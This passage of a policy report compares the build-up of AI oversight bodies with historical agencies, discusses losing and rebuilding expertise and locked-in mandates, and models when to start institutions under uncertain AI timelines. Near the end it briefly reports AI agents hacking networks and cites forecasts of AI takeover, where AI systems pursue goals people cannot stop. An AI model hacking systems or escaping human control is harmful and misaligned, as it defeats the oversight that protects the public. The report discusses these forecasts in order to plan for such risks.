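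### Are the AI bodies unusually fast?

The table gives times in months, counted from the decision to create each body or to give an agency the new task. For the American agencies founded before 2023, the decision date is the date of the law or reorganisation plan. For the IAEA it is the date of Eisenhower's speech, and for the OPCW it is the date the treaty opened for signature. An AI body counts as open when its first leader starts work or its founding decision takes effect.

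| Body and decision | Opening | First technical output | 100 technical staff | First binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2023 | 2 | 13, test results | About 32 | No legal power |
| US centre, November 2023 | 3 | 9, draft guidance | Probably not reached | No legal power |
| EU AI Office, January 2024 | 1 | 18, code of practice | No public count | None announced by month 34 |
| Japan's institute, December 2023 | 2 | 9, evaluation guide | Unknown | No legal power |
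| Aeronautics Branch, May 1926 | 3 | 7, inspection and rules | Unknown | 10, type certificate |
| AEC reactor licensing, August 1954 | Existing agency | Under 24, permit reviews | Over 110 in the licensing division | Under 24, construction permits |
| EPA, July 1970 | 5 | Inherited work continued | Inherited at opening | 5, pollution notices |
| IAEA, December 1953 | 44 | About 85, safeguards rules | Unknown | Reports to member states |
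| OPCW, January 1993 | 51 | 53, inspections | 48, as trainees | Reports to member states |

AISI's record looks impressive compared with that of the US nuclear regulator. Ten years after Congress told the AEC to license private reactors, the AEC's licensing division had 32 engineers reviewing applications. AISI had about as many technical researchers after 13 months, and they were studying a technology that changes much faster than reactors. The treaty bodies took more than four years to carry out their first inspections or issue their first rules, though they needed the agreement of dozens of governments.

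The AI bodies have been quick only at work that needs no legal power. The Aeronautics Branch opened about as fast as they did and was making binding decisions within ten months. The EPA was using inherited powers five months after Nixon's plan. AISI has existed in some form for more than three and a half years and still can't require a company to submit a model. In the FDA's review of older drugs, too, the scientific work was quick and the legal decisions were very slow.

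The comparison is arguably unfair to AISI, because it is a testing body and nobody asked it to license models. It also makes the older American agencies look quicker than they were, because it leaves out the years before their laws passed. In the EU, more than five years separate the Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 from the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers. On that measure, governments have been no quicker than usual at giving anyone authority over AI.

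The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, but the early speed is still valuable. The invented agency at the start could not begin hiring and training until its law had passed, but Britain has done much of that work without one. If Parliament gave AISI powers over developers, it would need lawyers, some other new staff and procedures for appeals, but it would already have people who had tested more than 30 models. Britain's voluntary licensing authority gave the fertility regulator a similar start in 1991. The AI Office, by contrast, has to build the capacity to check developers' claims while it is already responsible for enforcing the law.

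## Losing technical capacity and rebuilding it

Britain will keep its head start in AI testing only if it keeps its testers. A government can lose expertise in months that took years to build. The US cyber agency CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, most of them by early June. In 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised it on science and technology, and no other congressional agency set up a comparable team for more than 23 years.

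### Why capacity disappears faster than it grows

An agency has to win a budget, hire people and train them, and most of these steps can't start until the one before is done. The agency in the staffing model needed more than four years to train its first hundred people, even when only a tenth of its staff left each year. Cuts don't depend on a similar sequence of steps. Congress can close an agency by leaving it out of one spending bill, and managers can dismiss a hundred people in a single day.

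Experienced staff also take *tacit knowledge* with them, meaning skill they have never written down. The AEC's early reactor reviewers, for example, did not write down much of their method. A good inspector also knows whom to call at a company, and that person may speak frankly only because the two have worked together for years. A successor has to earn that trust again. The agency's reputation may suffer too, since specialists who have watched it dismiss its experts have reason to look for work elsewhere. If the people who leave are the ones who train recruits, the agency can't rebuild as fast as it first grew.

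### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress founded OTA in October 1972 because its members had to judge technical programmes largely on the word of the agencies that wanted to run them. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by executive branch experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

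The chair of a congressional committee could request a study, as could OTA's governing board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. OTA's staff then worked with contractors and panels of outside experts to define the question and gather evidence, and other experts reviewed the draft. The final report described Congress's options and the likely effects of each, but didn't recommend one.

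OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress limited it to 143 employees for its last decade, so it relied on contractors for much of its specialised knowledge. It produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

### Why Congress closed it

Even OTA's supporters often thought it was slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA tried to help sooner through briefings and testimony.

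Other critics thought OTA was partisan. The main dispute was over its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of setting out to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said decades later that OTA had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence, so Republicans had some reason to suspect that it served the majority, despite its balanced board.

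Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and set out to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who was responsible for the House bill funding Congress's own agencies, admitted that OTA had done "a good job" but argued that it duplicated the work of GAO and of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions. Some members wanted to move about 140 of OTA's 190 jobs and $15 million of its $22 million budget to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm CRS, and the transfer did not become law.

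The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*. Congress gave it $3.6 million to shut down but never repealed the 1972 Act that created it. American law therefore still provides for OTA's director, board and powers, although the office has no money or staff.

### Rebuilding at GAO

The agencies that Packard expected to take over the work were shrinking. Between 1985 and the late 2010s, Congress cut CRS by 29% and GAO by 41%, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon returned to their old level.

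In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO chose the use of biometrics at the border, consulted 35 outside experts and published its report in November 2002, five months after Congress had wanted the results. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year.

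Several members of Congress also tried to revive OTA. They came close in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it, but the final spending law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied Congress's needs that year, did not evaluate a revival. Michael McCord, a panel member, noted that Congress had chosen not to fund OTA for 25 years and questioned whether members would sustain a revived OTA.

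GAO announced a new science and technology team in January 2019, after Congress encouraged it to create a more prominent office. The team had 49 people that year and was projected to have 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Williams Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, some still in progress. Eight have artificial intelligence in their titles.

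| | OTA | GAO's science team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Up to 143 employees, plus contractors | 49 in 2019, a projected 175 in 2025 |
| Output | About 750 publications of all kinds in 23 years | 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025 |
| Leadership | A board of members of Congress, half from each party | The head of GAO |
| Other duties | None | Auditing science programmes and writing guides to good practice |
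| Legal basis for assessments | Its own statute | Instructions in committee reports, as of 2020 |

Congress now has more science staff than it lost with OTA, but they have more kinds of work to do and may do it differently. In the late 2010s, critics of GAO said its culture centred on audits and its reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's had. GAO says its assessments now include such options.

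The long gap mostly reflects a lack of political will. Once Congress asked for a larger team, GAO took about six years to grow past OTA's old staff limit. This supports Packard's view that an existing agency could do the work. But GAO later needed new money, a new team and more than a hundred extra people to do it, so it could not simply have absorbed the work in 1995, as he had suggested it could.

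The new team could shrink as well. In June 2025 a House spending bill proposed $415.4 million for GAO, roughly half its funding that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). MeriTalk reported that GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that he would have to cut at least 2,200 jobs, or 63% of the staff, and that the bill would undo the agency's work to build scientific expertise. Congress kept the budget flat instead, but costs rose, and GAO's request for 2027 would support 10% fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024. In April 2026 a House subcommittee voted to cut the budget by $200 million, which would eliminate about 1,000 jobs, according to POGO's *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability*, a letter from a group that campaigns for government oversight.

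### CISA's losses

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. By early June it had lost roughly 1,000 of them (Geller 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). In January 2026, Cybersecurity Dive described an internal report that counted at least 998 resignations, layoffs and transfers. The administration had also closed offices that managed CISA's partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies.

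The people who left CISA included members of the red teams that simulate attacks on computer networks, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026). *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations of ransomware attacks, also left. CISA has recently begun helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny (Bhakta, 2026).

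In 2026 CISA planned to hire 329 people, about a third of the number it had lost. In September roughly 250 candidates were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Record reported that Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, thought CISA needed about 600 new people. He expected the rebuilding to take about a year, possibly longer, once the Senate confirmed a new director. CISA has had no confirmed director in President Trump's second term, but Trump has now chosen Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, according to CyberScoop's *Nick Andersen*.

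The administration has also contradicted its own hiring plan by proposing a 2027 budget that would eliminate nearly 900 more positions at CISA. Specialists with an offer from the agency might reasonably wonder how long the job would last.

There is little good evidence of how much the losses have hurt CISA's work. State officials and industry leaders have reported slower responses and less support, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), a Democrat who opposed the cuts. In August 2026 Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate because they also thought little was known about the effects. GAO had not yet decided whether to do so. GAO has examined cuts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in the same department as CISA. It found that staff losses and poor planning had jeopardised FEMA's core work, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *GAO Confirms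 Trump Administration Gutted FEMA's Workforce, Weakening Disaster Response*. FEMA's experience makes similar damage at CISA more plausible, but the two agencies do very different jobs.

Supporters say the cuts were part of a wider effort to remove inefficiency, which they credit with saving more than $215 billion across the government. Dominik Lett, a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, has argued that errors in the published accounts make the savings hard to verify. The administration's plan to hire hundreds of people within about a year of the cuts suggests that CISA lost at least some employees it needed, although some of its posts may well have been unnecessary.

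### Adding the risk of starting again

Estimates of lead time usually assume that an agency keeps what it builds. Suppose instead that it needs *L* uninterrupted years to become effective, and that each year there is a probability *p* that a cut sends it back to the beginning. The average time until it becomes effective is then

((1 − p)^(−L) − 1)/p

years. The table gives the result for a quick agency and a slow one.

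| Annual risk of a restart | Needs 5 uninterrupted years | Needs 10 uninterrupted years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 2% | 5.3 years | 11.2 years |
| 5% | 5.8 years | 13.4 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 18.7 years |

The risk of a cut adds far more time to a slow project because a cut is more likely to interrupt it and destroys more work. If the risk is 10% a year, doubling the time an agency needs without interruption almost triples the average time it takes once cuts are included.

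The formula assumes that the government starts again at once, which is too optimistic, since Congress did not do so after closing OTA. It also assumes that nothing survives, which is too pessimistic, since CISA kept about two-thirds of its staff. Nobody knows the right value of *p* for an AI body. The American testing centre kept working through its changes of director in 2026. Even a modest risk is a reason to plan for a longer lead time and to protect the staff an agency already has.

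### What protects an agency

A statute gives an agency only limited protection. OTA and CISA both had one, but neither law guaranteed them money or staff. A statute does make an agency easier to revive. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work, lost its funding in 1995, and Congress revived it in 2009 by appropriating $1.5 million. A statute would partly protect the American AI centre from a Commerce Secretary, but not from Congress.

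Funding that lasts for several years addresses that problem more directly. MeriTalk reported that some of the staff CISA lost had left during a 76-day shutdown of its parent department. Some of them might have stayed if the agency had already had the money to pay them. The FDA's user fees have worked well for more than thirty years. Congress renews them for five years at a time, and if it deeply cut the agency's ordinary funding, the agency would lose the fees too. Representative Obernolte's bill for the AI centre is weaker because it would only authorise funding, which Congress would still have to provide.

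An agency's leaders can halt most of its work even when its funding is secure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 its acting director told the staff to stop almost all work.

Governments can also keep expertise in more than one place, though several teams need more specialists than one. This failed in 1995 because CRS and GAO received neither OTA's staff nor its budget. It has worked better in AI testing, where Britain's AISI still published some of its joint work with the American centre after the centre stopped publishing its safety reports. Other institutes could also go on using AISI's testing software even if AISI closed.

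OTA's balanced board gave it little protection. In 1995 the House never formally appointed its members to the board, and the senators on the board could not keep the office open by themselves.

A legislature also needs to be able to close an agency that does its job badly, as some critics believed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did, but it can do so without dismissing everyone who understands the subject. The rejected proposal to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service would have ended it as a separate agency and cut its budget by about a third, while keeping nearly three-quarters of its jobs.

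## When early institutions fix the wrong mandate

An agency can keep all its experts and still do its job badly if its mandate describes a technology that has since changed. *Mandate lock-in* occurs when early definitions, powers or routines persist after they no longer fit the technology. Agencies founded early are most at risk because their founders have to guess how the technology will develop.

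### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms have organised their lives and investments around the technology, so "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

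Regulations have a similar problem. They are easiest to write before firms have built products to comply with them, when regulators know least about what the products will be.

Collingridge advised governments to manage the dilemma by making choices that are cheap to correct, for example by keeping several technical options open and avoiding large fixed costs. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have made aviation and nuclear power very safe despite the dilemma. It argues that regulators cope best when a new technology causes familiar harms, such as air pollution. The harder cases include technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities, a description that fits AI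 models well.

### How a mandate becomes locked in

Legal definitions determine what an agency may examine. Before 1991, for example, IAEA inspectors routinely checked only the nuclear material that governments had declared. Changing such a definition means reopening a law or treaty and the old arguments about it.

Detailed rules can cause trouble even when the law is broad. If a rule requires a particular safety device, a developer whose design doesn't need it has to ask permission to leave it out.

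Agencies also hire and train people to judge current technology, and those people may misjudge the next one. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few experts set the agenda. His example was Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it, since a new rule would mean paying again and the old one also burdens their rivals. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, speculate that firms would rather have a poorly conceived rule than a changing one. Agencies also have reasons to leave old rules alone. Some officials told McCray and his colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. The AEC had even more reason not to question designs it had encouraged, because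 it promoted reactors as well as regulating them.

### Reactor rules written for water-cooled plants

The AEC issued its main reactor licensing regulation, Part 50, in 1956. The AEC and later the NRC developed their requirements mainly for large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Developers of reactors cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt or gas had to show how these requirements applied to their designs, or request exemptions. In its *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026), the NRC expected that without a new framework these developers would need exemptions "in many areas".

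Seeking an exemption takes engineering time on both sides, and the developer may not get one. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an assessment by a pro-nuclear think tank, calls the mismatch a persistent source of delay and uncertainty. It gives the example of operator rules that assume a large plant's staffing, which can become a major cost for a small or highly automated reactor.

In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write an optional framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024 and received 152 submissions containing 915 comments. It approved the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, and the rule took effect on 29 April. The NRC finished almost two years before its deadline, but more than seven years after the law was passed and 70 years after Part 50.

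Under Part 53, applicants have to work out for themselves which accidents their design could have and show that it would still protect the public. This suits unusual reactors but makes approval harder to predict. The Breakthrough Institute complains that the rule never clearly defines "safe enough", so applicants have to propose a standard as well as meet it. They also can't directly cite approvals the NRC gave under the older rules. A developer who values precedent may therefore prefer Part 50 or Part 52, a route the NRC added in 1989.

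The NRC is still changing its licensing rules. In July 2026 it proposed a further overhaul that ran to 553 pages (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it amended Parts 50 and 53 so that applicants can use earlier safety approvals by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Each change may help developers, but together they make it harder to choose a licensing route and plan around it.

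The cost of the old rules is easy to exaggerate. The NRC estimated that Part 53 would save the industry and the agency a net $152 million to $203 million over 66 years, depending on how it discounted future savings. This is small compared with the cost of building one large reactor. However, the NRC deliberately assumed few applicants, and no estimate can include designs that engineers abandoned because of the rules.

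The old rules didn't prevent approval either. Three weeks before it finished Part 53, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming under Part 50, less than two years after the company applied. The Office of Nuclear Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls this the NRC's first construction permit for a commercial power reactor that doesn't use water as a coolant, though the AEC had approved one, the Fermi reactor, in 1956. American utilities stopped ordering all kinds of reactors in the late 1970s, so the rules can't be the main reason that other designs were so rare. The lack of orders probably also explains why the rules didn't change, since there were few applicants to complain about them.

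### The AI Act and general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. A company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have been responsible for the tool's safety, although only the model's developer knew how it had been trained.

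EU member states were already drafting rules for general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They adopted their position a week later, and the European Parliament proposed its own rules for the underlying models in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for those models that December. Enforcement began three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's slow procedure helped, because a faster legislature might have passed the 2021 text and then had to start again.

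All developers of general-purpose models have some duties, but those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. They must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate of the total is

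C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters it would fall below.

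The compute threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But compute is an indirect measure of a model's capabilities, which are what the law is meant to address. Very few models exceeded the threshold when negotiators chose it, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that it believed did.

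By 2026 the threshold of 10^25 training operations was a poor way to tell the most capable models from the rest. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, but both almost certainly took far more than 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold doesn't distinguish them. Capable models can also fall below it, because better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model do more computing each time it answers a question, which the training total doesn't include.

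The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous enough to belong in the group. The threshold is therefore a starting point for judgement, and the Commission needs staff who can make that judgement.

### Whether waiting would help

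Defenders of early institutions reply that governments can amend a law, but reopening one lets legislators change other parts too. The EU changed the AI Act within two years of publishing it. The amending regulation banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which brought the European Commission's list of banned practices from eight to nine. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because standards were late.

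An institution founded late can also inherit a bad definition. The NRC, for example, opened in 1975 with licensing rules from 1956. Delay also gives companies time to become politically powerful. Wallsten cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers learning about it and companies gaining the power to shape the rules. But Wallsten warns that premature rules in a fast-moving field can draw investment and talent into unproductive work, which then makes the rules harder to change.

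The reactor and AI cases suggest that how quickly a wrong mandate is corrected depends largely on how visible the mistake is. ChatGPT made the gap in the AI Act obvious to legislators across Europe. The mismatch in the reactor rules mostly bothered a few developers, and it lasted for decades.

### Broad mandates and expiry dates

One remedy is to pass a broad law and leave the details to regulations that officials can change, but officials may not change them without pressure. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act required adequate protection of the public without prescribing a type of reactor, so the NRC could have replaced Part 50 at any time. However, the NRC wrote Part 53 only after Congress ordered it to.

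Broad mandates also make the law less predictable, because a company can't tell which duties will apply when its product is ready. They also move important choices from elected legislators to officials. For example, the European Parliament and the member states can block a proposed change to the AI Act's computing threshold, but they can't amend the proposal. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret ambiguous laws instead of deferring to agencies. A vague American AI law could therefore leave the regulator and companies waiting for a court to decide what it means.

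A legislature can tell an agency to review its rules regularly, but agencies often don't. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered reviews of existing regulations. McCray and colleagues found that these orders produced few results. They also found six policies that promised a review every two, three or five years, but couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened.

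Expiry clauses are harder to ignore, because the rule or power ends if the legislature does nothing. The law on drug user fees expires every five years, and Congress used the 2007 renewal to let the FDA spend fees on monitoring a drug's safety for as long as it is on sale. But an expiry clause can end something useful by accident. In July 2023 Congress let a chemical security programme lapse, and the US cyber agency CISA lost its power to inspect high-risk chemical plants. Companies may also put off spending on compliance if they think a rule will soon expire.

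### Planned adaptation

McCray and his colleagues studied a more demanding approach they call *planned adaptation*, in which the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule and pays for research or investigations to inform that decision. They examined 32 American initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five that met both conditions. Some of the others changed rules without gathering new evidence. The road safety agency carefully studied the effects of its past rules but apparently never used the results to revise them.

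Their best example is air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, outside experts check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a change. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform these reviews. The EPA at first measured all suspended particles together. As evidence grew that small particles did the most harm, it moved to a standard for those under 10 micrometres across, and later added one for those under 2.5.

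The figures that McCray and colleagues cite imply that controlling particle pollution produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. But the EPA often missed the five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several of them only after lawsuits and court orders.

Planned adaptation in aviation relies on accident investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board instead of scheduled reviews. In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another changed the rule. This separation protects the evidence from political pressure, but it can also let each group blame the other for a bad decision.

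The main drawbacks of regularly reviewing rules are uncertainty for companies and continual work for everyone else. Advocacy groups may fear that richer opponents will wear them down if every rule is always open to challenge. Review programmes also need steady funding. Reviews of American nutrition standards became irregular after the National Institutes of Health stopped providing core funding in 1995.

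The survey shows that planned adaptation is possible but doesn't prove it produces better rules, since the researchers had no comparison group and found their cases informally. Others have since proposed wider uses. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes adaptive drug licensing, in which a regulator approves a drug early for a limited group of patients, monitors them closely and then adjusts the licence. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered similar methods for self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

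A five-year review cycle would be much too slow for a computing threshold or a test of AI models. An AI regulator would need to review them at least once a year, and again whenever a model did something the regulator had not anticipated in its rules.

### Skills that outlast the rules

Wallsten argues that rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, and that only the ability to assess the technology and adjust has lasting value. Recent experience mostly supports this. The AI Security Institute, for example, replaced a hacking test that had become too easy for models without needing Parliament's permission. NRC reviewers judged a sodium-cooled reactor under rules written for water-cooled ones.

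Skill can go out of date too. The NRC's expertise in large pipe breaks, for example, was little help at Three Mile Island. General skills, such as designing a fair test or investigating an accident, transfer better than detailed knowledge of one design. But even skilled staff depend on companies to cooperate if they have no legal powers.

Some rules also last much longer than others. The US government has investigated air accidents since 1926, and that duty did not have to be redefined when jets replaced biplanes. A duty to report serious incidents, keep records or admit inspectors is likely to stay useful too as AI changes. Rules that specify a design or a number are likely to need replacing much sooner.

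## Choosing when to start under uncertain AI timelines

A government that waits before founding an AI institution will know more about the technology and can write a better mandate, but it may still be hiring when the danger arrives. How long it can safely wait depends on two uncertain factors, the institution's lead time and *capability arrival*, which is the date when AI systems first have an ability the institution is meant to govern.

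### The readiness condition

Suppose a government starts building an institution *s* years from now, the lead time is *L* years, and capability arrival is *T* years away. The institution will be ready in time if *T* is greater than *s* + *L*. Since nobody knows *T* or *L*, the government has to estimate a probability:

P(T > s + L)

In an invented example, *T* is equally likely to be 2, 4, 8 or 15 years, and *L* is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 10 years. If the two are independent, there are 12 equally likely combinations.

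| Lead time | Ready if the government starts now | Ready if it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | When T is 4, 8 or 15 | When T is 8 or 15 |
| 6 years | When T is 8 or 15 | When T is 15 |
| 10 years | When T is 15 | When T is 15 |
| Chance of readiness | 6 in 12, or 50% | 4 in 12, or 33% |

The difference comes from only two combinations, a three-year project when the capability arrives in year 4 and a six-year project when it arrives in year 8. In general, starting now instead of *d* years later changes whether an institution is ready in time only if the capability's arrival time, *T*, falls between the project's length, *L*, and *L* + *d*. If the capability arrives sooner, the institution is late either way, and if it arrives later, the government could have waited.

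The simple condition ignores how late an institution is, though being one year late is usually better than being five years late. In the example, the average delay is 1.9 years if the government starts now and 3.7 years if it waits, counting an institution that is ready in time as zero years late. For a continuing harm, such as AI-assisted hacking, a government should therefore consider starting even if it is sure to be late, but a late institution is no use against a single irreversible disaster.

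### The cost of starting early

Starting now is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of having an institution ready in time, multiplied by the harm that institution would prevent, exceeds the cost of building early. The harm prevented is less than the total harm, because even an effective institution will sometimes fail. The cost includes revising the mandate if the technology outgrows it.

Suppose that starting three years early costs an extra $120 million in salaries and computing, and that there is a 40% chance the government will have to repair the mandate, costing it and companies a combined $200 million. The expected cost is then $200 million. Since starting now raises the chance of readiness by one-sixth, doing so is worthwhile if a ready institution would prevent more than $1.2 billion of harm. If companies had built their products around the faulty mandate and the repair cost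 $2 billion, that threshold would rise to about $5.5 billion.

This calculation is least helpful for the worst dangers. Almost any spending looks justified if the harm is large enough, so the result depends on how likely the institution is to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody has good evidence about that.

### What the 2026 forecasts measure

In 2026, forecasters have published very different dates for advanced AI, partly because they are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that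 most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On those numbers, an institution that takes ten years to build would have about an 80% chance of being ready before AGI even if the government waited three years to start.

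But many dangers don't depend on AGI. A model can break into computer networks without outperforming people at other jobs, such as accounting, and OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. Because the hacking capability has already arrived, governments can only shorten the time they spend without an effective institution. Other forecasters use milestones narrower than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

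The most alarming recent forecast came from Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", while people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover requires people to lose control of a capable system, so its probability differs from the probability that the capability arrives.

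Christiano gave a number more useful for planning when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). If he is right about superintelligence, an institution that takes more than a year to build has at most a two-in-three chance of being ready for it. His timelines were much longer in an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

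METR, the independent evaluator, measured a rate of progress instead of forecasting a date. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

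A planner can use such a rate to adjust a forecast that assumed the old pace. If everything in the invented example arrived in half the time, the chance of readiness would fall from 50% to 25% for a government that starts now, and from 33% to 8% for one that waits three years. Starting now would still add about 17 percentage points. This adjustment assumes that the faster pace lasts and also applies to the dangerous ability, neither of which METR has shown.

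Some evidence suggests that the longer forecasts are too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they predicted in six months usually took six to 18. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

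Todd's review covers a short period and only forecasts he chose, so it doesn't show how far off a forecast for 2050 might be. He also found that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Forecasts are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that, among the forecasters it followed, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A government that changed its plans with each revision would have slowed down in 2025 and then had to catch up.

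### Which work to start first

The readiness condition applies separately to each piece of work. The table compares starting now with starting in three years, using rounded lead times loosely based on the historical cases.

| Work | Assumed lead time | Starting now makes the difference if the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A testing unit in an existing department | 1 year | 1 to 4 years from now |
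| A trained inspectorate | 3 years | 3 to 6 years from now |
| A full set of technical standards | 6 years | 6 to 9 years from now |
| A treaty with inspectors | 10 years | 10 to 13 years from now |

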